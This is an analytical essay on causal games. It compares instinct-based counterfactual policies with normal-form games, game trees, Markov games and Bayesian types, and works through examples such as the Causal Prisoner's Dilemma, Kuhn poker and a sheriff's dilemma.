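When M is −1 and player 1 can override instinct, player 1 ignores instinct and gets 0, the same as in the ordinary game. If player 1 can also do the opposite of instinct, player 1 gets a bonus of +1/2 for the mismatch every time. So a model in which following instinct is harmful can be just as good for player 1 as one in which following it is helpful.

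As with the gambler, a lone player's equilibrium payoff is never below the ordinary one. With several players, new options can make some or all of them worse off, but proving that this can happen in every normal-form game would require a different argument.

### A larger matrix

We can add rows and columns for instinctive and counterfactual policies to the ordinary matrix, as in the 4×4 table for the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma. The result is a normal-form game with finitely many actions, so it has a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Maiti and colleagues use this step to prove that their own equilibrium concept always has a solution.

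This matrix can be very large. In a two-player game with three moves, each player has 27 rules, so the matrix has 729 cells. We can calculate all of its payoffs from a smaller table, which gives the expected payoffs for each pair of instincts and each pair of moves, by weighting the table's entries by the probabilities of the pairs of instincts. There are nine pairs of each, so the table has 81 cells. With four moves, the matrix has 65,536 cells and the table has 256.

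The payoffs in the larger matrix must also satisfy a constraint. When a player has two moves, the payoffs from following instinct and doing the opposite must have the same sum as the payoffs from the two fixed moves. This is because, under any given hidden circumstances, following instinct produces one of the two moves and doing the opposite produces the other. In the casino, 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.30 + 0.30. In scenario M2 of the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, if player 2 always defects, player 1's payoffs satisfy −8.88 + 0 = −6.96 + (−1.92).

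An arbitrary 4×4 matrix need not satisfy this equation. For example, no CNFG could give a player 5 for doing the opposite of instinct and 0 for each of the other three actions. An experimenter could use the equation to test the causal model. If the measured payoffs violated the equation by more than chance would explain, consulting the instinct must change something besides the move, perhaps because it takes time or makes the player nervous.

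### Is the causal model then unnecessary?

In the July 2025 revision, Maiti and colleagues accept that a causal game can be written as a normal-form game whose matrix has extra rows and columns. They consider the objection that the causal model then adds nothing, and argue that it is still needed to calculate the matrix, carry out the actions, choose among kinds of action, and learn.

#### Calculating the matrix

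Maiti and colleagues point out that the payoffs from instinctive and counterfactual actions depend on the underlying causal model and are hard to recover without it. The ordinary payoff matrix cannot supply them, and records of instinctive play can be misleading, as they were for the two suspects.

But a researcher could also measure the payoffs directly, by asking some gamblers in a casino to notice which machine they were about to play and then play the other one. They would win 45 per cent of the time, and the researcher could enter 0.45 in the matrix without knowing anything about drink, blinking lights or SCMs. So Maiti and colleagues are right that the payoffs must come from somewhere other than the ordinary matrix, but an SCM is only one possible source.

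An SCM is more useful than a payoff matrix when conditions change. Suppose better lawyers reduce the probability of bad circumstances in M2 from 0.6 to 0.3 for each suspect. Someone with the SCM can put the new probability into the same formulas. A suspect who follows instinct against a defector now gets −4.62 instead of −8.88, and mutual defection gives each suspect −1.68 instead of −1.92. Someone with only the 4×4 matrix would have to measure all 16 cells again.

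#### Carrying out the actions

A payoff matrix lists actions without specifying how to carry them out. Maiti and colleagues note that the causal definitions of the three kinds of action do specify what a player has to do. Whether people or machines can do it is partly an empirical question.

However, ordinary payoff matrices lack instructions too. The word "defect" doesn't explain how to betray an accomplice, and a modeller can attach instructions to any row.

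The causal model does help us decide which rows belong in the matrix. We could calculate a payoff for "cooperate exactly when your circumstances are good", even though the suspects can't see their circumstances. In M2, they can follow this rule by doing the opposite of their instinct. If their instincts were unrelated to their circumstances, they couldn't follow it. A modeller with only the payoffs could include the row by mistake, whereas the SCM specifies which hidden factors the instinct reflects.

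#### Choosing among kinds of action

In Maiti and colleagues' solution concept, players first choose which kinds of action to keep available, then play the game that remains. For instance, a player might keep only the interventional actions. An unlabelled matrix doesn't show which rows are the same kind of action.

Labeling which row is the instinctive action and which are the interventional ones would fix this, because we could then work out every restricted game from the larger matrix. Maiti and colleagues do something similar without any causal structure. They let the suspects in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma choose in advance whether to keep only cooperation, only defection, or both. The equilibrium payoff is still −1.9 each, because if both keep only cooperation, either can gain by keeping defection as well. The causal model gives a reason for grouping actions by how they depend on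 instinct, but the calculation requires only the groups and the payoffs.

#### Learning

The larger matrix also doesn't show how instincts relate to moves, which matters to players who have to learn the payoffs from experience. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player has an instinct to play rock, plays paper instead, and wins. Nine of the 27 rules turn rock into paper, and the win is evidence about all of them. A learner who treated the rules as unrelated would update only the estimate for the rule in use. A learner who recorded the instinct would need to estimate only nine payoffs, one for each combination of instinct and move, at least against a rival whose strategy stayed the same. With five moves, there would be 25 combinations and 3,125 rules.

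Maiti and colleagues make this point mainly about rivals, whose instincts a player usually can't see. A rival's moves may then look random even if they follow a simple rule. A learner needs some account of how the hidden instinct relates to the move and the payoff, which a matrix of average payoffs doesn't provide.

This is a good reason to keep more than the larger matrix, although the learner may not need a full SCM. A table of payoffs for each combination of instincts and moves is often enough, as it nearly was for the casino algorithm that recorded the instinct. Maiti and Bareinboim use a similar approach in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*. When everyone's instincts become visible after each step, their algorithm estimates how often the instincts occur and what follows from them, then solves a Bayesian game in which each player's type is their instinct.

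### An older dispute about the normal form

Game theorists have long disagreed about whether a payoff matrix can replace a more detailed description of a game. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that the normal form of a game tree contains everything relevant to rational play, even after we merge strategies that always give the same payoffs. Others thought the order of moves also mattered.

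Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market and, if it enters, the incumbent decides whether to start a price war. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, each gets 1 without a price war and −1 with one. The payoff matrix has an equilibrium in which the firm stays out because the incumbent plans to start a price war if the firm enters. The game tree shows that this threat isn't credible, because once the firm has entered, the incumbent would get −1 from a price war and 1 without one.

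A defender of the normal form can reach the same conclusion from the matrix. Planning a price war never gives the incumbent more than planning to avoid one, and it gives less if the firm enters, so a careful incumbent would not choose it. The disagreement is about whether such principles can always replace the information in the tree.

The larger matrix of a causal game similarly lists all the policies and their payoffs but leaves out how the instincts arise. A player can still find a best response without the causal model if they know this matrix, can carry out every policy in it, and care only about expected payoffs. The casino's ordinary matrix has a more basic limitation than the entry game's, which includes every plan available to both firms. It has no row for "play the other machine", so no principle of rational choice could select that policy from it.

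## Can a game tree or a Markov game express such policies?

A game tree can express "play the other machine" if the modeller adds the gambler's instinct as something the gambler observes before choosing. The obvious tree for the casino leaves the instinct out. It has one decision point with two branches, M1 and M2, so it offers the same two strategies as the ordinary matrix. Game trees also contain other kinds of counterfactuals, which are easy to confuse with counterfactual policies.

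### Choices at points that play never reaches

A strategy in a game tree specifies an action at every one of a player's information sets, even those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) discusses a game in which player 1 either ends play immediately or continues to a second stage, where both players choose simultaneously. Player 1's strategy must include a choice for the second stage even if player 1 plans to end the game in the first. Bonanno points out in *Reasoning about strategies and rational play in dynamic games* that the definition of a strategy therefore contains implicit counterfactual statements about what players would do at information sets they don't reach.

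These statements matter because other choices depend on them. In the market-entry game, a firm that stays out does so because of how it expects the incumbent would respond to entry. Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal.

It can be hard to establish which of these statements are true. Suppose player 1 unexpectedly continues in the game above, so player 2 gets to move. If player 2 assumes only that both players will act rationally from then on, player 2 should choose action e. If player 2 also asks why a rational opponent gave up the chance to end the game, player 2 should choose f instead. Player 1 ends the game under either theory, so watching rational people play would not show which theory is right. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games*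 concludes that an account of rational play does not need such statements.

Counterfactual policies differ because they depend on the player's instinct as well as the player's position in the game. The gambler always chooses a machine at the same decision point, so a plan for other decision points wouldn't help.

### Players whose intentions show

Another counterfactual is how rivals would respond if a player changed strategy. Game theorists usually assume they wouldn't. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop this assumption and give an example in which two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and with probability ε the discussion leaks. A firm that learns of a plan to sue it will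 sue as well.

If the other firm intends to cooperate, a firm expects 0 from planning to cooperate and r − εp from planning to sue. With a reward r of 1, a cost p of 20 and a one-in-ten chance ε of a leak, planning to sue yields −1 on average, so both firms can rationally cooperate.

Halpern and Pass formalise this with a function that takes the current state of the world, a player and a new strategy, and returns the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy. The rivals may act differently in the new state. Common belief in rationality then rules out far fewer strategies than usual. It excludes a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff from some alternative, and players repeat this test as strategies drop out. Cooperating could bring a firm 0 and suing could bring it r − p, which is negative, so cooperation is not ruled out.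 *Translucent Players* (2014) applies the same idea to social dilemmas and defines an equilibrium in which players cooperate with positive probability.

Halpern and Pass considered putting the leaks into a game tree but found this awkward. The tree would need a probability for each leak, a response to the leak, a chance that the response leaks too, and so on without limit. It is also unclear what it means to intend an action that one may revise after a leak.

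In a causal game, by contrast, a player who considers switching from "follow instinct" to "do the opposite" treats the rivals' rules as fixed. The player's instinct may still be informative about the rivals' moves, as it was for the two people who had seen the same advertisement. Robert Stalnaker draws a similar distinction in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (reprinted in 2016). The structure of a game prevents one player's choice from influencing another's, but one choice may still be evidence about the other.

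### Converting a tree into a causal game

In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim use the example of two siblings who must share two wrapped presents. The older sibling proposes to keep both, one or none (2–0, 1–1 or 0–2). The younger sibling accepts or rejects, and if they reject, neither gets anything. How much each sibling enjoys the outcome depends on how many presents they get and whether the presents suit them. The presents suit each sibling with probability 1/2, independently, but the wrapping hides what they are.

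| A sibling's payoff | No presents | One present | Two presents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presents suit them** | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Presents don't suit them** | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| *Average* | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each present is worth 1 on average, so siblings who ignore their hunches are playing an ordinary sharing game. Its tree has one information set for the older sibling, three for the younger (one after each proposal), and six endings.

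Maiti and Bareinboim give an algorithm that converts any finite tree into a causal game:

1. Create an action variable for each player's information set. For the siblings, this means one variable for the older and three for the younger.
2. Create a variable for each chance move, with the same probabilities as in the tree.
3. Draw an arrow to each action variable from the earlier moves that the player can observe at that point.
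4. Add an outcome variable, whose function follows the moves through the tree until it reaches an ending.
5. Add a payoff variable for each player, whose function looks up the payoff at that ending.

If all players use interventional actions, the resulting game has the same strategies and payoffs as the tree. The algorithm includes functions for chance, the outcome and the payoffs, but none for the players' decisions, so the modeller has to supply the instincts, as when converting a payoff matrix.

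Once the modeller has done so, every action variable has a value in every draw of the hidden factors, including the two variables for proposals the older sibling didn't make. We can therefore find what the younger sibling would instinctively have done after a different proposal by intervening on the proposal and running the model again with the same hidden factors. This does not settle the disagreement about whether player 2 should choose e or f, which concerns what a rational player would do.

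### How large the two descriptions are

Maiti and Bareinboim also show that a causal game that reproduces a tree never needs to be more than a constant factor larger than the tree, provided its functions are written compactly. A table for the outcome variable would need a row for every combination of values of the action variables, which for the siblings is 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 rows. The function can instead be written as instructions that follow the moves from the root, which takes only as many instructions as the tree has branches.

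In the other direction, some causal games are exponentially smaller than their trees. Suppose two players with two moves each interact for n rounds, and each round's rewards depend only on the current moves and a yes-or-no state. A causal model needs a few functions per round, so its size grows linearly with n. The tree must list every sequence of moves. With four combinations of moves per round, ten rounds produce 4^10 sequences, or just over a million.

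The description is shorter, but not because it models instincts. Maiti and Bareinboim's own example is a Markov game, and that much older format describes the same interaction just as briefly.

### The same tree with different instincts

Suppose the siblings have good hunches about the presents. The older one's instinct is to propose 2–0 if the presents suit them and 0–2 otherwise. The younger one's instinct is to accept 2–0 regardless, and to accept any other proposal only if the presents suit them.

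If both follow instinct, the older sibling gets 6 when the presents suit them and 1 when they don't, an average of 3.5. The younger sibling gets nothing half the time, which is worth 0 on average. The other half of the time they receive an offer of both presents, which they accept for 6 if the presents suit them and reject for 1 if not. Their overall average is 1.75. (Maiti and Bareinboim print 1.25, but their payoff table gives 1.75.)

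In the ordinary tree, one equilibrium is for the older sibling to propose 1–1 and the younger to reject only 2–0, so each gets 1. Both siblings do better than this by following instinct.

Now suppose the siblings misjudge the presents. The older one proposes 0–2 when the presents suit them and 2–0 when they don't, and the younger one accepts 0–2 only when the presents don't suit them. Following instinct then yields −1.5 for the older sibling and −0.75 for the younger. The tree of interventional moves and average payoffs is unchanged, so it has the same equilibria.

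Maiti and Bareinboim prove that, for any equilibrium of a finite game tree in which each player has at least one real choice, there is one causal game where instinctive play gives every player more than the equilibrium payoff and another where it gives every player less. To construct these games, they attach a copy of the matching pennies bonus, which averages zero for fixed moves, to each information set.

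As written, the proof also gives these bonuses at information sets that play doesn't reach, so the younger sibling could receive one for a reply to a proposal that nobody made. The proof would also work if it gave bonuses only at information sets that play reaches. A fixed move would still earn nothing on average, and players whose instincts sometimes choose each available move would reach every information set with positive probability.

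### Markov games

A Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the stochastic game, replaces the tree with a set of states. In each state, all players move at once. The current state and their moves alone determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A player's total payoff is the sum of their rewards over a fixed number of steps, or a discounted sum if the game has no end. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with one state.

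A strategy in a Markov game can depend on the state and perhaps on the history of play, but a Markov game includes no function that specifies what a player would do without a strategy. Maiti and Bareinboim therefore state the same theorem for Markov games as for game trees.

The March 2026 proof of this version doesn't cover every case. It makes each player's instinct follow the equilibrium strategy and gives player 1 a bonus of

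$$M\big(\mathbf{1}\{U_1 = X_1\} - \pi_1^*(X_1 \mid s)\big),$$

where $U_1$ is player 1's instinct, $X_1$ is the move player 1 makes and $\pi_1^*(X_1 \mid s)$ is the probability of that move in equilibrium when the state is s. If the equilibrium strategy is to defect with certainty, the instinct is always to defect and the bonus from following it is M(1 − 1) = 0. The instinctive payoff then equals the equilibrium payoff for every M. Maiti and Bareinboim acknowledge in a footnote that the strict inequality fails if player 1's equilibrium strategy involves no randomisation. Their proof for trees doesn't have this problem, because it uses instincts that give every move a positive probability.

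In *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (May 2026), Maiti and Bareinboim avoid the problem by making the instinct independent of the equilibrium. They pick a player with at least two moves, a and b, and set that player's instinct to a with probability p and to b otherwise. Playing a adds λ/p to the player's payoff when the instinct is a, and subtracts λ/(1 − p) when it is b. Playing b adds nothing. A player who always plays a therefore gains p × λ/p − (1 − p) × λ/(1 − p) = 0 on average. A player who follows instinct plays a only when it adds to the payoff, and gains p × λ/p = λ on average.

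In one round of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, let a be cooperation and p be 1/2, and suppose that player 2's instinct is always to defect. An instinctive player 1 gets −7 or −1.9 with equal probability, plus an average bonus of λ, for an expected payoff of −4.45 + λ. If λ is 3, this is −1.45, above the equilibrium payoff of −1.9. If λ is −3, it is −7.45. Player 1's occasional cooperation would raise player 2's payoff to −1.2. To prevent this, Maiti and Bareinboim add to player 2's reward a similar term that also averages zero for fixed moves and brings player 2's instinctive payoff back to −1.9.

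This adjustment for the other players is not always enough when the game lasts several rounds, because it corrects for the effect of the first player's instinct on current rewards but not on which states come next. Suppose player 1's first move determines whether the next round takes place in a good state, worth 1 to each player, or a bad one, worth 0, and nothing else affects rewards. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses the good state and both get 1. If player 1's instinct is a coin toss, player 2 gets only 0.5 on average, and the adjustment is zero because player 1's move never affects player 2's current reward. Player 2 gets less than the equilibrium payoff in both causal games, although the theorem requires a causal game in which no player does. The theorem is still true, because we can make the term in player 2's reward as large as necessary without affecting the payoffs from fixed moves.

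### Adding the instinct to the tree

Maiti and Bareinboim conclude from these theorems that causal games are strictly richer than game trees. But a larger tree can include the instincts.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) provides most of what we need. It fixes a causal model's hidden factors and builds a game tree in which each agent chooses the value of one variable. Each agent moves after the agents whose variables affect its own. Each ending of the tree corresponds to the causal model under the interventions that led there. The agents' natural behaviour, which follows the model's own functions, is one combination of strategies in this tree.

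Their example is a semi-autonomous car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant as its three agents. The driver is distracted and there is an obstacle ahead. If all three agents behave naturally, the driver keeps going, the detector reports the obstacle, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. If the detector deviates by not reporting the obstacle, the assistant's natural response is to keep driving, and the car crashes. The tree for this example has 13 nodes, including eight endings. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that the size of such a tree grows at most in proportion to the size of a complete table of the model's functions. This bound is consistent with the exponential gap above, because a complete table can be exponentially larger than the equations.

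Each of these trees is for one setting of the hidden factors. To represent a causal game, we can combine them as follows.

1. Start with a chance move that draws the hidden factors with their probabilities in the causal model.
2. After each possible draw, attach a copy of the original tree, with the payoffs for those hidden factors.
3. At each decision point, use the player's natural function to work out the instinct from the hidden factors and any earlier moves that affect it.
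4. Put two of a player's decision points in the same information set if the player has made the same observations and had the same instincts up to that point.

In the casino's game tree, chance draws one of four combinations of drink and lights, and the gambler has a decision point after each. The two points where the gambler's instinct is to play M1 form one information set, and the other two form another. A strategy assigns a machine to each information set, so the tree's four strategies are the gambler's four rules from the causal game, with the same payoffs.

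The siblings' tree grows from six endings to 24, six for each combination of tastes. The older sibling has two information sets, one for each instinct that can occur, and therefore nine strategies instead of three. The younger sibling has one information set after 2–0, because their instinct there is always to accept, and two after each of the other proposals. This gives the younger sibling 32 strategies instead of eight.

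If the siblings have good hunches, following instinct is an equilibrium of this larger tree. The older sibling gets the highest possible payoff for their tastes, and the younger sibling gets the best payoff available after each proposal.

The information sets also determine which kinds of action players may use. If we merge the gambler's two information sets, the gambler can no longer consult the instinct and has only the two interventional actions. To let a player follow instinct or make a fixed move, but not deliberately go against instinct, we can keep the merged set and add a third branch, "go with my instinct", that leads to the instinctive move. So the larger tree can represent every kind of action in a causal game, as long as the game is finite and the modeller knows how the instincts relate to the hidden factors.

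The appropriate tree depends on what the player notices. Rubinstein argues that a good game-theoretic model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, which may differ from the physical rules of the world. On this view, the two-branch tree is a reasonable model of a gambler who pays no attention to instinct, and the larger tree suits a gambler who considers it.

We can extend a Markov game in the same way by including every player's instincts in the state. Maiti and Bareinboim do this in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, although they describe it as a proof device. In scenario M2 of the repeated Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, the single state becomes four, one for each pair of instincts. Because the instincts in M2 match the suspects' circumstances exactly, the payoffs in these four states are the four columns of the original payoff table.

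An ordinary Markov game lets every player see the whole state, but a suspect should see only their own instinct, so the larger game is a partially observable Markov game, in which players may see different parts of the state. The construction also requires new hidden factors in each round, as Maiti and Bareinboim assume. If a suspect had the same bad lawyer in every round, instincts from earlier rounds would be informative too, and the state would have to include the lawyer or those earlier instincts.

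### How much of the gain is extra information?

Maiti and Bareinboim report two experiments in which players who use their instincts beat players who use well-known strategies for the ordinary game. In both experiments, the instincts contain information that the opponents don't use.

One experiment repeats the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma with new circumstances in each round. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. In scenario M1, where suspects read their circumstances correctly, Maiti and Bareinboim report that a player who follows instinct averages −0.08 per round and tit-for-tat averages −3.56. They calculated these averages from rounded one-round payoffs, while the averages below use the unrounded payoffs.

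| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Player's average | Tit-for-tat's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | −1.92 | −1.92 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| **Follow instinct in M1, or do the opposite in M2** | −0.10 | −3.55 |
| **Follow instinct in M2, or do the opposite in M1** | −4.31 | −1.62 |

Tit-for-tat does badly in M1 because the move it copies was a response to the previous round's circumstances. An instinctive player in M1 cooperates in 40 per cent of rounds, so tit-for-tat also cooperates in 40 per cent, but without regard to the current circumstances. It averages −5.28 in rounds when it cooperates and −2.40 in rounds when it defects, so always defecting would have been better. In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim ran the game for 10,000 rounds with a player who had learned to use the instinct. Tit-for-tat totalled about −35,000 and always defecting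 about −23,000, close to the totals expected from these averages.

The best strategy against tit-for-tat that ignores instinct is to always cooperate, which yields −1.02 per round. Using the instinct well improves this to −0.10. A suspect with no instincts who could see whether their own circumstances were good would also get −0.10, by cooperating when they were good and defecting otherwise. In the larger tree, seeing the circumstances and noticing the instinct produce the same information sets. The whole gain of 0.92 is therefore the value of knowing one's own circumstances.

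But the result also depends on how someone uses the information. In M2, someone who follows instinct gets −4.31, while someone with the same information who does the opposite gets −0.10.

The other experiment uses Kuhn poker, which is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. A single round of betting follows, in which a player may bet one more chip and the opponent must match it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. In Maiti and Bareinboim's version, a player's body language hints at their card and influences the opponent's instinct. The hint indicates the correct card 80 per cent of the time and the other possible card 20 per cent of the time. For example, when a player with a queen faces a jack, their instinct is to bet in 80 per cent of cases and to fold in the rest.

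When players alternated roles, those who could use their instincts won chips on average from opponents who played the ordinary equilibrium strategy. We can see why from the case of a player who has a queen and faces a bet. In equilibrium, one such bet in four is a bluff with a jack, and the rest come from a king. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so it also loses one on average. Without further information, the player does no better by calling than by folding.

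If the body language indicates a jack, the probability of a jack rises from 1/4 to 4/7, and calling wins 2/7 of a chip on average. If it indicates a king, the player should fold and lose one chip. The first case occurs 35 per cent of the time, so the average result is 0.35 × 2/7 − 0.65 × 1 = −0.55. Reading the opponent's body language therefore saves 0.45 chips each time this situation arises.

An ordinary game tree gives the same answer if it includes a chance move for the body language and lets one player see the result. The causal model explains why a hunch about whether to bet contains information about the opponent's card, but the player's gain comes from having that information. This leak is easier to put in a tree than the leaks Halpern and Pass describe, because it reveals a card that has already been dealt rather than a decision the opponent might still change.

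The experiment gives this information to only one player and has the other use a strategy designed for a game without it. An opponent who knew that their face revealed their cards would probably bluff differently. If both players could read each other equally well and alternated roles, neither would come out ahead on average in equilibrium, because the game is zero-sum.

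## Is an instinct just a private type in a Bayesian game?

A Bayesian game can express every counterfactual policy if the modeller makes each player's instinct their type. The larger tree for the casino already has this structure, because chance draws the hidden factors and the gambler then observes one fact about the draw. But the Bayesian game doesn't record that a player's type is also the move they would make by default.

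Types usually represent facts that players know about themselves. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, a worker knows whether their ability is high or low, while a firm that might hire them knows only the odds. A gambler with an urge to play M1 doesn't know what caused it, but a Bayesian game doesn't require players to understand where their types come from. They only have to observe the type and know how it relates to payoffs and to the other players' types. Harsanyi's original paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*, covers players who are unsure about payoffs, which strategies others have, or what others know.

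### The translation

To turn a two-player causal game into a Bayesian game:

1. Keep the physical moves as the actions.
2. Make each player's type their instinct.
3. Set the prior probability of each pair of instincts, $p(x_1', x_2')$, to the total probability of the hidden factors that produce it.
4. Set the payoff from each pair of moves, given a pair of instincts, to the expected reward: $v_i(a_1, a_2; x_1', x_2') = E[Y_i(a_1, a_2, U) \mid X_1' = x_1', X_2' = x_2']$.

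For any pair of rules $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$\sum_u P(u)\,Y_i\big(h_1(X_1'(u)), h_2(X_2'(u)), u\big) = \sum_{x_1', x_2'} p(x_1', x_2')\, v_i\big(h_1(x_1'), h_2(x_2'); x_1', x_2'\big).$$

The left-hand side is player i's payoff in the causal game, and the right-hand side is their payoff in the Bayesian game. Both add up the same terms. The right-hand side first averages over the hidden factors that produce a given pair of instincts, with both players' moves fixed, and then averages over the pairs. Every pair of rules therefore has the same payoffs in both games, so the games have the same best responses and equilibria.

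| Causal game | Bayesian game |
|---|---|
| **Instinct** | Type |
| **Counterfactual policy** | Any strategy (a map from types to moves) |
| **Interventional action** | A constant strategy, with the same move for every type |
| **Instinctive action** | The identity map, which makes the move that the type names |

Some versions of the format also include a function that can produce the instinct. In *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2023) starts from a set of states of the world and gives each player a signal function that maps states to types. We can use the hidden factors as the states and the player's natural function as the signal function.

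A Bayesian game normally lets players use any map from types to moves. The modeller can limit a player to certain kinds of action by hiding the type and, if needed, adding a "go with my instinct" action, as in the larger game tree.

In scenario M2 of the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, each suspect has one of two types, an instinct to cooperate or an instinct to defect. The prior probability is 0.36 that both have an instinct to cooperate, 0.24 for each mixed pair, and 0.16 that both have an instinct to defect. The payoffs for each pair of instincts are one column of the original payoff table. Player 1's expected payoffs, given their own instinct, are as follows.

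| Player 1's instinct and move | Player 2 follows instinct | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instinct to cooperate, cooperates** | −4.10 | −1.30 | −11.60 | −8.80 |
| **Instinct to cooperate, defects** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Instinct to defect, cooperates** | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Instinct to defect, defects** | 0 | −1.20 | −4.80 | −6.00 |

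A suspect whose instinct is to cooperate always does better by defecting, so player 2 must either always defect or do the opposite of instinct. If player 1's instinct is to defect, then against either rule player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and loses at least 4.80 by defecting. Both suspects therefore do the opposite of instinct, so standard Bayesian reasoning finds the equilibrium of the causal game.

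### The sheriff's dilemma

Maiti and colleagues stress that types differ from instincts. In an appendix to the July 2025 revision, they argue that information, as game theorists usually understand it, is "orthogonal" to the causal kinds of action, meaning that a modeller can add either without the other. They define a Bayesian game as a causal game in which players observe their types and use only interventional actions. Their causal Bayesian game also allows instinctive and counterfactual actions.

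In their example, a police officer faces an armed suspect, and both must decide at the same moment whether to shoot. The suspect is a criminal with probability 0.1 and a civilian otherwise, and only the suspect knows which. If criminals shoot and civilians do not, the officer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Probability | Officer shoots | Officer holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal** | 0.1 | 0 | −2 |
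| **Civilian** | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |

An officer who always shoots gets 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 on average, and one who never shoots gets 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. Maiti and colleagues imagine that Congress makes this calculation and passes a law against shooting.

But officers also have instincts. In one scenario, they are well trained and their instincts are right 90 per cent of the time, whether the suspect is a criminal or a civilian. An officer who follows instinct holds fire against a criminal with probability 0.01 and shoots a civilian with probability 0.09, for an average payoff of 0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × (−1) = −0.11. In the other scenario, instincts are right only 10 per cent of the time, and the average payoff from following them is 0.09 × (−2) + 0.81 × (−1) = −0.99. If officers would otherwise follow their instincts, the law does harm in the first scenario and good in the second. Maiti and colleagues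 nevertheless assign both scenarios the same Bayesian game.

The two scenarios have the same Bayesian game only because that game gives the officer no type. If we include the officer's instinct as a type, the prior depends on the officer's training.

| | Well trained | Poorly trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal, instinct to shoot** | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **Criminal, instinct to hold fire** | 0.01 | 0.09 |
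| **Civilian, instinct to shoot** | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| **Civilian, instinct to hold fire** | 0.81 | 0.09 |

When a well-trained officer has an instinct to shoot, the suspect is equally likely to be a criminal or a civilian. Shooting then yields −0.5 and holding fire yields −1. When the instinct is to hold fire, the chance that the suspect is a criminal is only one in 82, so holding fire is much better. The best Bayesian strategy is therefore for a well-trained officer to follow instinct and for a poorly trained officer to do the opposite. Both strategies yield −0.11. Congress went wrong by analysing a game in which officers had no private information.

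The assumption that criminals shoot and civilians hold fire needs some defence. Maiti and colleagues call these the suspects' dominant strategies, but their full payoff tables don't support this. A criminal who faces an officer who never shoots gets 1 by holding fire and −1 by shooting. If suspects respond strategically to an officer with no signal, the only equilibrium is for nobody to shoot, and the officer gets −0.1 instead of −0.2. An officer who has the 90 per cent signal does better by acting on it, whatever the suspects do. Criminals then expect gunfire and shoot, and the officer gets −0.11, slightly less than without the signal. The comparison between −0.2, −0.11 and −0.99 therefore requires the suspects' behaviour to be fixed.

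### Maiti and Bareinboim's own reduction

In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim treat a player's instinct as a private type. They write that the problem "reduces to a Bayesian Game" because each player can base their action only on the current state and their own instinct. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and solves one such game for each state, with payoffs that combine the current reward with the value of what comes next. For larger problems, they give each player's neural network the player's instinct as an extra input, which they call "a privately observed Bayesian type".

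Maiti and Bareinboim describe a Bayesian equilibrium as stronger than an equilibrium in counterfactual policies, because it requires a best response after every instinct and not just on average. For exact equilibria, the two requirements are the same for any instinct that can occur. If a rule prescribed a move that was not a best response after such an instinct, replacing that move with a best response would raise the player's average payoff.

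Maiti and colleagues also come close to accepting the translation in their 2025 report. In its list of questions and answers, they write that once an agent interrupts an action and notices it, the intuition "becomes a new type of information". A counterfactual policy differs from an interventional one only in what it conditions on, and game theorists have long represented such differences with types. This is true even though, as Maiti and colleagues rightly say, a player could see a coin toss without having an informative instinct, or have the instinct without seeing the toss.

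Types are also more general than instincts. An instinct has only as many possible values as the player has moves, so an officer choosing whether to shoot has at most two possible instincts, however many cues produce them. A worker who decides whether to work or shirk, and whose ability can take five levels, has five possible types but at most two possible instincts. A causal game therefore needs a separate observed variable for ability, which Maiti and colleagues allow for in their causal version of Bayesian games.

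### Correlated equilibrium

Instincts can also help players coordinate. Game theorists usually model coordination without communication as a correlated equilibrium, in which a device such as a shared coin sends each player a signal. Each player follows a rule that turns signals into moves, and no player can gain by switching rules.

Maiti and colleagues use the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple wants to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers ballet and player 2 prefers football. If both go to the ballet, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both go to the football, and both players get nothing if they go to different places.

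In the symmetric equilibrium without a coin, each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They meet at each event with probability 2/9, so each gets 2/9 × (2 + 1) = 2/3 on average. Maiti and colleagues give this as 0.75. If both instead go to the ballet when a shared coin lands heads and to the football when it lands tails, they always meet, and each gets 1.5 on average. Neither gains by deviating, because they would then spend the evening alone.

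In the causal version, what is on that evening affects both payoffs and instincts. There are four equally likely cases.

| | Ballet stands out | Football stands out | Both are major events | Neither is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both at the ballet** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Both at the football** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

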